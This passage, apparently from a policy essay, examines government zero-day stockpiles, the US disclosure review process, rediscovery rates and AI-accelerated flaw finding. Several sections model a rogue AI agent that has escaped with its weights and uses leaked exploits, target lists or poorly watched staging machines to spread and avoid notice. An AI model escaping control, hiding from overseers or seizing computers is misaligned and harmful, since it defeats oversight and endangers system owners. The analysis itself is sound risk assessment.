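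In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail. The exploit results are hard to reconcile with his denial, at least for the comparison with Opus 4.6. But if Schneier is right, premise 5 is more doubtful, because models that anyone can use would find flaws just as well.

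### Break-ins without a secret flaw

Many intruders never use a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. According to Greig's account of that research in *Google* (2026), the number of flaws made public each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

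Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than look for new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that flaws discovered by AI are also more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely. A worm needs this kind of remote control, among other things.

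An agent doesn't need a leaked list to find machines either. WannaCry tried random internet addresses and searched the local network for other machines. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 scanned more than 90 percent of the internet in under ten minutes.

The Slammer figure comes from *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026). Healey, who helped an investment bank recover from that worm, expects widespread flaws to become the main cause of serious incidents again, as they were in the early 2000s. His argument depends on a distinction between vulnerability and deception. A spy who wants particular documents from a well-defended ministry relies heavily on deception, because they have to stay hidden for months. An attacker who doesn't much care whom they hit needs only a flaw that many computers share. Healey puts ransomware gangs and states seeking large-scale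 disruption in this second group, and an agent whose only goal is to gain more machines would belong there too.

Healey thinks AI helps this sort of attacker the most, because it finds shared flaws faster than their owners can fix them. Five years ago, about ten months passed between the publication of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack. He estimates that the gap is now three hours. If he is right, a government's few dozen secret flaws would add little to an already very large supply.

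Part of Healey's historical evidence is weak. He cites losses of over $250 billion from worms between 1999 and 2004, but that total comes from Johansmeyer's list, whose early entries are unreliable. And no worm has yet repeated the damage of 2017, despite the large number of new flaws this year.

### What a leaked exploit still offers

Elite exploits are still rare, even though ordinary flaws are now plentiful. Mozilla explains that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted area that takes a further exploit to escape. Mozilla also doesn't build exploits to check its ratings, so its count of 180 high-severity bugs is not a count of working ways into a computer. Its records show that the models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

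Windows has become harder to break into as well. EternalBlue alone gave an attacker full control, but Halstead and Righetti think doing the same today would probably take a chain of three or four exploits. Mythos has produced some very powerful exploits, including one that gives full control of FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, without any action by the victim. But far fewer than ten million machines run FreeBSD, and none of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met all their criteria for an elite exploit. Experts with very large computing budgets were also directing Mythos, and a rogue agent would have neither the experts nor the budgets.

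Exploit prices are one way to check whether this is still true. One broker's top price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Halstead and Righetti reason that if lone hackers could build elite exploits, so many people would sell them that prices would quickly collapse. A collapse would be good evidence that AI had enabled lone hackers to build them. Their price data mostly predate Mythos, so it is too early to tell.

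Another reply, that companies restrict their strongest models while anyone can download a leaked exploit, works much better for human attackers than for rogue agents. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations, and the version it released to the public, Fable, has strong safeguards against hacking. But access rules apply to customers. An agent running on a restricted model already has the model's abilities, and if it escaped with its weights, the filters on the company's servers would no longer apply. The restrictions do limit agents built on models that anyone can download, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos.

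A finished exploit also saves time and computing power. An agent that works out each break-in from scratch has to run its model for every machine it attacks, which takes far longer than repeating a single attack as WannaCry did. The saving matters most to an agent running on a few captured chips. Healey cites a test in which Mythos turned known flaws into eight different exploits within hours for well under $20,000, which is trivial for a company but may be more than such an agent could spend. But once the agent has built one reusable exploit, its copies can use it with as little time and computing power as a leaked one would take.

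Usable flaws may also become scarce again. Healey, borrowing Rob Joyce's image of a forest fire that clears out old software, thinks most flaws might eventually be found and patched. Halstead and Righetti suggest that defenders could start to benefit 6 to 12 months after such AI tools are released, as new software that developers have checked with AI replaces the old. Any exploit that survived in a government's stockpile would then be valuable again to both AI agents and spies. But AI would be eliminating stockpiled flaws during the same period, so few exploits might survive.

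### How much elite exploits would add

Halstead and Righetti consider a scenario in which an AI model that anyone can download, and that has no safeguards, enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They estimate that this would raise the expected damage from the year's first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion.

Experts and forecasters also estimated the risk directly. The median expert gave a 41 percent chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 under this scenario, about three and a half times the figure without it. The median forecaster gave 15 percent, a threefold rise. Together, the direct estimates suggest the risk would rise three- to fivefold.

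The multiples are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. The median expert expected all worms to cause $15 billion in damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress, and the median forecaster expected $10 billion. Worm damage averaged about $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025, and Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible. Their own estimates are also very uncertain, with the top of each 90 percent range ten to a hundred times the bottom.

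The survey covered hobbyists, criminals and states, not rogue agents. The scenario also differs from a leak, because AI that builds elite exploits could keep supplying new ones as owners patched the old flaws. A leak gives everybody the same few exploits, which lose most of their value within months.

The estimate suggests that elite exploits would do a lot of harm if more attackers had them, as premise 3 of the stockpile argument implies. But it undermines another part of the argument, because once any moderately skilled hacker with a free model can make these exploits, a capable agent presumably can too, and a leak from a government adds much less.

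The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, although a later chapter of the study gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would already be at this level if anyone could download it without safeguards.

### A worked example

A simple formula separates the stockpile's contribution from the rest of the danger:

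added yearly harm = chance of a leak × chance that a rogue agent uses it × (harm with it − harm without it)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that an elite exploit leaks, and a 5 percent chance that a rogue agent then uses it. Suppose also that the agent would do $12 billion of damage with the exploit and $2 billion without it, a difference of $10 billion. The stockpile then adds 0.10 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $50 million, of expected damage a year.

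The last term matters most for premise 5. A more skilled agent does more damage without the leaked exploit, so the exploit makes less difference. The table keeps the first two chances fixed and varies the agent's skill. Its figures are also invented.

| Agent's own skill | Harm with the leaked exploit | Harm without it | Difference | Added yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds few useful flaws | $12 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $50 million |
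| Exploits known flaws quickly | $13 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Builds exploits that are nearly elite | $14 billion | $13 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |

The stockpile's contribution falls by 90 percent from the first row to the last, but the last row describes a far more dangerous world, because the agent there does $13 billion of damage without any government's exploits.

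The decline may not be this smooth. More capable agents would probably be more likely to survive outside anyone's control and to get a leaked exploit working. If the chance of use rises from 5 percent to 15 and then 20 percent down the rows, the added harm rises from $50 million to $75 million, then falls to $20 million. Stockpiles would then matter most in the middle period, when agents are capable enough to use a leaked exploit but still need one.

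People would also use leaked exploits to do harm, without any AI. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 together did roughly $11 billion of damage. With the same invented 10 percent chance of a leak, a repeat of those attacks would cost an average of $1.1 billion a year, 22 times the $50 million from rogue agents. Rogue agents would be the main reason to worry about a stockpile only if they were much more likely or much more destructive than assumed here.

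### Three imagined agents

Premise 5 is most plausible for an agent running on a small model that anyone can download. Such an agent needs only one graphics chip, so it can make independent copies on more machines than a larger agent could. It is poor at finding flaws, so a fresh leak might give it a better exploit than it could build in years.

But a weak agent would waste much of the opportunity, because it would have to find suitable machines, avoid notice and repair its own mistakes within the few months before most owners installed the patch. Weak models are also improving. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions of the browser. An agent with that ability has a new source of exploits whenever a software company publishes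 a patch.

An agent that runs on a model like Mythos and has escaped with the model's weights can find software flaws itself and turn newly published ones into exploits within hours. A leaked stockpile might give it a faster start, or an elite exploit when its own search had found only lesser ones. That could matter a great deal during an outbreak, when hours matter to defenders, but it would matter much less over a year, because the agent could keep searching. A shortage of suitable hardware would probably limit the agent more than a shortage of exploits, and leaked exploits would do little to fix that.

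The third agent belongs to a state, which has armed it with zero-days and then lost control of it. This doesn't require a leak, so the formula uses the chance that the state loses control instead of the chance of a leak. If that chance were 1 percent a year and the exploits made a difference of $10 billion, the stockpile would add $100 million a year, twice as much as in the first example. The 1 percent is invented, like the other numbers, and no public evidence would help anyone choose a better one.

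How much the exploits added would depend on which ones the state gave the agent. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report that US Cyber Command has budgeted for more "low-equity" tools in 2026, meaning cheap ones that it can accept losing, though they are a small part of its spending. A sensible commander would give an autonomous agent these tools and save the best zero-days for operations under human control. A capable agent could probably find equivalents of the cheap tools itself, in which case the stockpile would add very little.

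Premise 5 is therefore mostly false for the strongest agents. It is still fairly plausible for weak agents, though they are less able to take advantage of a leak. The stockpile could matter more for the armed agent than for either of these, but that case is the most speculative of the three.

### The value of a target list to an agent

A leaked target list would do little to help an agent spread widely, because scanning is fast and takes few resources. The list would be more useful to an agent looking for particular machines.

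The addresses go out of date. If half the entries on a list of 1,000 machines stopped being useful each year (another invented rate), 125 would still be useful after three years and about 16 after six. The newest entries in the Shadow Brokers' first list were six years old. An agent could check every address on such a list very quickly, but it could also find machines by scanning, without the list.

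Some of the information in a list stays useful for longer. A scan can show that a server exists and what software it runs, but often not that it belongs to a ministry, or that the small company operating it connects dozens of banks to a payment system. The leaked files about Swift's service bureaux contained information of this kind, and a bureau may keep the same client banks long after it replaces a server. This information could help an agent that was trying to get money, or whose original task involved attacking a particular country, but it would be no use to one that only wanted more computers. A capable agent could work out much of it from public sources, so here too the weaker agent gains more.

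If Flashpoint was right that the first list consisted of staging servers, a recent list of that kind might also help an agent stay hidden, even if few of the machines were powerful enough to run its model. Hackers prefer to launch attacks from machines whose owners don't watch them closely, and an agent trying to survive would look for the same kind of machine. A scan can't easily show how closely an owner watches a machine.

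The most dangerous list would be a recent one that included working passwords, as the banking files reportedly did when they were new. Even a weak agent could use the passwords at once, and no patch would stop it. The owners could lock it out by changing them, provided somebody told them about the leak.

For most other lists, the added harm is probably small. If a list added $100 million of harm instead of $10 billion, the same invented chances would give an expected added harm of $500,000 a year. The actual harm would vary widely around that average, because nearly all of it would come from the rare list that was both recent and full of sensitive places.

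## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Premise 6 proposes a change in policy, so this section describes how governments decide now. The US has published a fairly detailed account of its procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In Washington, "equities" are the interests that agencies have in a decision. For example, the NSA can use a flaw in Windows for spying, but the same flaw endangers power companies that Homeland Security helps to protect, so both agencies have an equity in it.

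### How the US process came about

The US government adopted its review process in 2010 as a secret policy and released a redacted copy in 2015 after EFF sued. The policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), required agencies to submit newly discovered flaws to a review board, which would settle disagreements by majority vote. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they already knew about, though they were expected to volunteer any that looked especially dangerous. The NSA could therefore keep, without review, any flaws it had collected by 2010.

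For several years the US government mostly did not follow the process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally.

In April 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites use for encryption. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had exploited it. The government denied this and, to support its denial, revealed a review process that favoured disclosure. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, then listed nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed keeping a flaw. They included how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. He thought that building a huge stockpile and giving up secret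 flaws altogether would both be against the national interest.

Schwartz and Knake, two former White House officials, argued in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that the government could, without endangering its sources, reveal how long it keeps flaws before disclosing them. CyberScoop reported that they also wanted Homeland Security to take over the NSA's role in the disclosure process and agencies to stop buying flaws under non-disclosure agreements. In November 2017 the White House published a new charter for the process, which kept the NSA in its role and still allowed such agreements.

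### Who decides, and about what

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

The process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It doesn't cover exploits for known flaws, stolen passwords, implants or target lists, so even a perfect process would cover only part of what a government could leak.

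The Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month, makes the decisions. Its permanent members are the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Justice, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA and US Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Other departments can join when a flaw affects them, but because the flaw is secret, someone would first have to tell them about it. The health department has no permanent seat, although hospitals were among the worst-hit victims of WannaCry.

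As the board's secretariat, the NSA circulates submissions, organises discussions and keeps the records. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the NSA is also one of the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret. The 2010 policy tried to address this by giving the job to the NSA's defensive branch and telling it to stay neutral. The secretariat also can't decide alone to keep a flaw. The NSA's expertise may give it more influence than its administrative role does, since the other members probably rely on it to judge how hard a flaw is to find and how valuable it is.

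### An imagined flaw goes through the process

Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a file-transfer program that runs on 12 million machines, including servers in American hospitals and in a foreign ministry. The NSA submits a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to keep the flaw secret.

The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, so they know by Tuesday. They then have five business days to reply. Homeland Security objects because of the hospitals, and the two sides have another seven business days to agree. They don't, so by Thursday of the third week the case is waiting for the board's next meeting.

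Besides keeping or disclosing a flaw, the board can advise selected organisations on protection without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, or inform the software's maker by "indirect means", which Zetter notes the charter doesn't explain. In this case the board votes six to four to keep the flaw, on condition that the NSA uses it only against the ministry. Homeland Security appeals through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and loses.

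If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public. An agency that learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw must tell the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. If they choose to disclose it, the NSA has seven business days to tell the maker.

Suppose that in the fourth month a contractor's employee secretly sells a copy of the exploit. The emergency review happens only if an agency learns that someone is using it. Otherwise the board will probably renew its decision at the end of the year, believing that the exploit is still under American control. Trenchant took about two and a half years to learn that any of its code had leaked, long enough for a flaw to pass two annual reviews.

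### Does the board consider leaks, worms or AI agents?

The charter lists the questions that board members should consider. Many concern defence, such as how widely people use the product, how severe the flaw is, how likely others are to find it, whether owners would install a patch, and whether enough of them would do so to offset the harm of alerting attackers. The last of these is part of the comparison in premise 6. Others concern the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work, and whether some other method would do. The rest concern how relations with companies and foreign governments would suffer if people learned that the US had known about the flaw.

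None of the published questions covers how likely the government's own exploit is to leak. The closest is how likely hostile groups are to discover the flaw or acquire knowledge of it, and a careful board member could take "acquire" to include theft. But that question doesn't mention how many contractors have a copy of the exploit, how well they protect it, or whether a capable target might record it in use. The omission is surprising, because the White House published the charter only seven months after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. Daniel's nine questions from 2014 don't mention leaks either.

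Some of the charter's questions bear on whether a flaw would suit a worm, but none covers this directly. Board members should consider what access an attacker needs beforehand, whether the flaw is enough by itself to do harm, and how many products it affects. Someone who combined those answers would recognise a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited. But the board could also treat them separately and never consider how fast an attack might spread. Adding one question about self-spreading would probably be the easiest way to improve the list.

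None of the questions in the 2017 document covers AI agents acting by themselves, but adding one might not change many decisions. If an agent can do great harm with a flaw, criminals usually can too, and the board already considers them. AI probably matters more to the existing question of whether others will find the flaw, because a 2024 judgment that they were unlikely to find it may now be badly out of date.

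A longer list of questions would help only if members could answer them. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for the risk of a flaw. Even Microsoft struggles to estimate that risk, because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and other equipment it doesn't know about. Aitel and Tait, who think the US should keep more flaws, described the process as possibly "poorly thought out guesswork", according to Hackett.

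### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. In practice, agencies can leave out flaws they buy under non-disclosure agreements or get from foreign governments. They must still report each one to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has left out.

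The FBI kept the method it used to open the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone out of the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. FCW's *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures* (2016) describes how that decision drew new attention to the process. The bureau could argue that it had nothing useful to submit, since it never had the details of the flaw.

Without the exemption, some sellers would take their flaws to another buyer because the US might tell the software's maker, and an ally might stop sharing flaws. But sellers want secrecy agreements mainly for flaws they plan to sell more than once, so the exemption may remove from review the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have. Those flaws could also leak from the most places.

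### What the government reports

The process is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress, but the law requires reports about it. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many flaws they excluded from the process, and how many the government disclosed. That report is classified, but a public appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that software makers are known to have patched.

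The appendix for fiscal year 2023 gave the first count of disclosures, 39, but no count of patches. The omission is odd because the 2010 policy already directed agencies to report what happened after they shared a flaw, including any protective measures. Without that information, the government can't tell whether its disclosures made anyone safer. Congress never required the public appendix to include the number of flaws the board considered or kept.

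Ten of the 39 flaws, about a quarter, were ones that the board had kept in an earlier year, so the annual review does sometimes change a decision. Moussouris told Zetter that the board must have judged at each earlier review that the risk had not risen enough for the agencies to stop using them. Nobody outside the government knows what changed in 2023. The agencies may have learned that somebody else was exploiting the flaws, or they may have had no more use for them. If they had no more use for them, the government would have given up very little by disclosing them, and the disclosures would be weak evidence that it puts defence first.

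An aide to Senator Wyden listed other things the public can't see, including how often agencies with offensive missions outvote the defensive ones. Healey warned in the same article that the Trump administration could reverse the default and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. The law would allow this, but the intelligence agencies would have to tell the congressional committees about any significant change in how they choose which flaws to submit.

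### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain published an outline of its equities process in November 2018. GCHQ runs the process and, like the US, starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. If the panel can't agree to disclose it, a more senior board decides, and the hardest cases can go to the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year.

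The British process is more concentrated in the intelligence agencies than the American one. Even the National Cyber Security Centre, its main advocate for defense, is part of GCHQ. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of GCHQ, oversees how the process works, while the American board has no such independent overseer. Britain also exempts some flaws from the process, including those in products that their makers no longer support and those that an ally has already put through a similar review.

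China has published nothing comparable about how its agencies decide which flaws to keep. Its best-known rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies that make network products, a category that includes most software, to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also restricts researchers from publishing details before a patch is ready, and from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

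An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used open-source software, and told the software's maintainers in November 2021. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

Because companies must report a flaw within 48 hours, the Chinese state usually learns of it well before a patch exists. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, though its evidence was mainly the timing. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council traced how reports could pass from the ministry to bodies connected with China's main civilian spy agency. The rule gives Chinese intelligence an obvious opportunity, but nobody has publicly followed a particular flaw from a company's report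 to an attack.

American officials are more likely to conclude that they need more flaws than to conclude that they should disclose more. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council study that recommended the US strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive. If the US disclosed more flaws, it would protect everyone who uses the affected software, including Chinese users, but China would not be obliged to do the same.

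Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell digital products in the EU to report any flaw in those products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

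More than 50 security experts objected to a draft of this rule in a 2023 open letter. They feared that dozens of government bodies would have access to a current collection of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services might misuse and hackers might steal. The final law lets the response teams delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't eliminate it.

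The EU's collection should be much smaller than China's, because companies only have to report flaws that someone is already exploiting. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month. If makers reported every one and took a month to patch it, the collection would contain around 18 unpatched flaws at any time. The true number is probably lower, since attackers often start only after a patch is out. A theft would still do serious harm, because many groups could then exploit flaws that only one had been using. A rogue agent that got into the collection would find descriptions of flaws rather than finished tools, but the abilities described earlier might let it build the tools itself.

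### The NSA and Mythos

All these procedures date from a time when serious new flaws were fairly rare. In spring 2026 the NSA began testing Anthropic's Mythos on Microsoft software, and its speed at finding flaws reportedly impressed officials. They did not reveal which flaws the model had found or whether the agency already knew about them (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). It was also unclear at the time whether the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks.

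A month later, there were reports that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, adds that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA has not confirmed this. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that the agency also declined to comment on the separate test in which Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems.

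The NSA has good reason to use a model like Mythos. Uren (2026) points out in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that finding and exploiting flaws is a core part of the agency's work, and thinks it should try AI for both attack and defence. But every new flaw in Windows can serve either purpose, and the government has not said publicly how it handles the flaws Mythos finds.

Under the charter, a previously unknown flaw that an NSA analyst finds with Mythos should enter the process like any other, unless an exemption applies. But the board may not have time to handle so many flaws. Suppose the NSA found 1,000 new flaws a year and another agency objected to its recommendation on every one. The board would have about 83 cases at each monthly meeting and, at ten minutes each, would need nearly 14 hours to discuss them. Agencies would presumably agree on most flaws without a meeting, but every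 flaw they kept would come back for review a year later. Healey and Daniel, who both know the process well, argue that it must change to handle the large number of flaws found with AI.

Many flaws might also wait a long time before anyone submits them. An agency submits a flaw only after deciding that it qualifies, and AI models produce candidates much faster than people can check them. Of the roughly 38,000 candidates in Anthropic's public tally, outside firms had reviewed only about one in six by November. If the NSA has a similar backlog, it could hold thousands of probable flaws that neither a review board nor the software makers know about. Although nobody would have decided to stockpile them, a thief who stole the list could use a capable AI model to check it and start building exploits.

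## How long a secret flaw stays secret

A review board can estimate fairly well how many hospitals run a program, but it is much harder to estimate whether somebody else will find the same flaw in it. Much of the debate over disclosure depends on that second estimate. In the example of the front-door lock that opens with a sharp tap, the police can keep the mistake secret at almost no risk to the ten million households if nobody else will ever notice it and the police's own notes don't leak. But if burglars are going to notice it next month, keeping quiet leaves every household exposed just so the police can open a few suspects' doors.

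### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence officials use the term "nobody but us" (NOBUS) for a flaw that only the United States can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained it in 2013 with the example of a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no other country has the computers, the NSA can leave the weakness in place and use it without exposing Americans to anyone else.

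This assumes that the US has skills or equipment that its rivals lack, which was never safe to assume for every flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that Heartbleed went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it independently within days of each other. A rival also doesn't need the ability to find a flaw if it can catch an exploit in use and copy it, as APT31 did with EpMe.

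### RAND's private collection

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often rediscovery happens. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, examined 207 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. The public did not yet know about more than half of them, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, and researchers rarely get to see such flaws. Ablon and Bogart did not name their supplier but thought the collection fairly representative of what a capable state might hold.

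Ablon and Bogart found that other people had discovered and made public less than 1 percent of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7 percent after a year. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but according to Durusau's blog summary of the findings, a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw indicated how long it would stay secret, which makes it hard for a board to judge any single case. Ablon and Bogart concluded that disclosing a flaw might give people only modest protection and that stockpiling could be a reasonable choice.

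The collection held only 207 flaws, so 5.7 percent of it is about a dozen. Herr and colleagues add that accurate dates existed for only 61 percent of the collection, and that nobody else can check the data because they remain secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, while critics of retention worry about rivals who find a flaw and also keep it secret. If a Chinese team had found one of the 207 and told nobody, that discovery would not count toward the 5.7 percent. The article adds that the measure might also overestimate the risk from such rivals.

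### Harvard's public records

A software company usually needs weeks or months to patch a flaw after somebody reports it, and during that time a second person may report the same one. Herr and colleagues at Harvard used public bug records and data from Google to count how often this happened, almost entirely among flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
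| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These shares are probably too low in one respect, because the count stops when the patch comes out. After that, people have little reason to report the flaw again. Some rediscoveries also go unrecorded. OpenSSL's records, for example, list only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed. Other problems push the shares up. Bug hunters read about one another's finds and then search the same part of a program, so some discoveries are not independent. A few people also report one flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

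The paper's first version, from July 2017, gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing system had generated. Herr and colleagues also suggested there that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. In October they removed the calculation behind that figure and wrote that any estimate about flaws the government held could only be an educated guess.

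### Why the two rates differ

Ablon and Bogart took flaws that professionals had collected for use and checked whether the public had also found them. Herr and colleagues started with newly reported flaws and counted a match between any two finders, whatever their skill. A flaw that an outsider has just reported is probably easier to find than one in a professional's private collection. A new tool or a reward may also have drawn several people to the same code at once. More than 60 percent of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first find.

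Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, fit this explanation. Of the most severe flaws in its data, 16.9 percent had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down. The flaws that states want are likely to be both severe and hard to find, though severe flaws aren't always hard to find.

For the years the two studies cover, RAND's figure is therefore the better guide to a state's stockpile, and the Harvard range is more relevant to the flaws that are easier to find. The Shadow Brokers' files provide a sample from a real stockpile. Someone else had found and used one of five serious flaws in those files before the leak. Herr and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into a sample of five.

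### From a yearly rate to a stockpile

A small yearly rate adds up when a government keeps a flaw for a long time. If every flaw has the same chance *c* of rediscovery each year, then:

chance of rediscovery within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

At RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw within 6.9 years is about 33 percent (1 − 0.943^6.9). At 20 percent a year, near the top of the Harvard range, the chance within five years is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). A government with 50 secret flaws should expect other people to find about three of them in a year at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody finds any of the 50 in a year is only about 5 percent, even at the lower rate.

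The formula simplifies a lot by assuming a constant rate, which RAND's own numbers don't fit. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 14 percent of flaws come to an end each year, more than twice the 5.7 percent. Applying the 20 percent figure to five years is even less reliable, because it extrapolates from the weeks and months before a patch.

Both studies also used data from before AI models could find flaws in bulk. The table shows the effect of a higher rate. The rates in its last two rows are hypothetical.

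| Yearly rate | Rediscovery within two years | Within five years | Time until half have a second finder | Finds among 50 flaws in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | 11% | 25% | 12 years | 3 |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 3 years | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 1 year | 25 |
| 80% | 96% | over 99% | 5 months | 40 |

At the rate in the last row, other people would know about 40 of the 50 before the American board's first annual review.

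### What AI does to the rate

Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes AI as moving the search for flaws from sparse to dense sampling. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws that a skilled person could find, and people outside the government find 57 of them a year. Any one secret flaw then has a 5.7 percent chance of being found in a given year. If AI helps outsiders find 500 a year, the chance rises to 50 percent.

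But AI also finds flaws that people would have missed. If the number of findable flaws grows to 10,000 at the same time, 500 finds a year give each flaw only a 5 percent chance of being found that year. So the huge number of flaws that AI models found in 2026 doesn't by itself show that rediscovery has become more likely, and duplicate reports of the same flaw are better evidence.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer for Linux, the operating system on most web servers. Tarreau said that the kernel's security list received two or three bug reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct. He also said that every day there were cases of two people finding the same bug, which had "never happened before".

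In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to another mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because they can't know who else used the same tool and kept quiet. Greg KH (2026), another kernel maintainer, added that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was telling anyone who had found a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's documentation now tells developers to treat such flaws as public.

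The same thing happened in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, three parties reported the flaw within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Researchers raced to patch it as details leaked online, according to Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*.

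A flaw's age used to be some evidence that it was hard to find. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the months from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase comes from the overall rise in reports, and outside the Linux kernel the age of a flaw is usually unknown. But a board that kept a flaw secret because nobody had noticed it in a decade should probably reconsider that decision.

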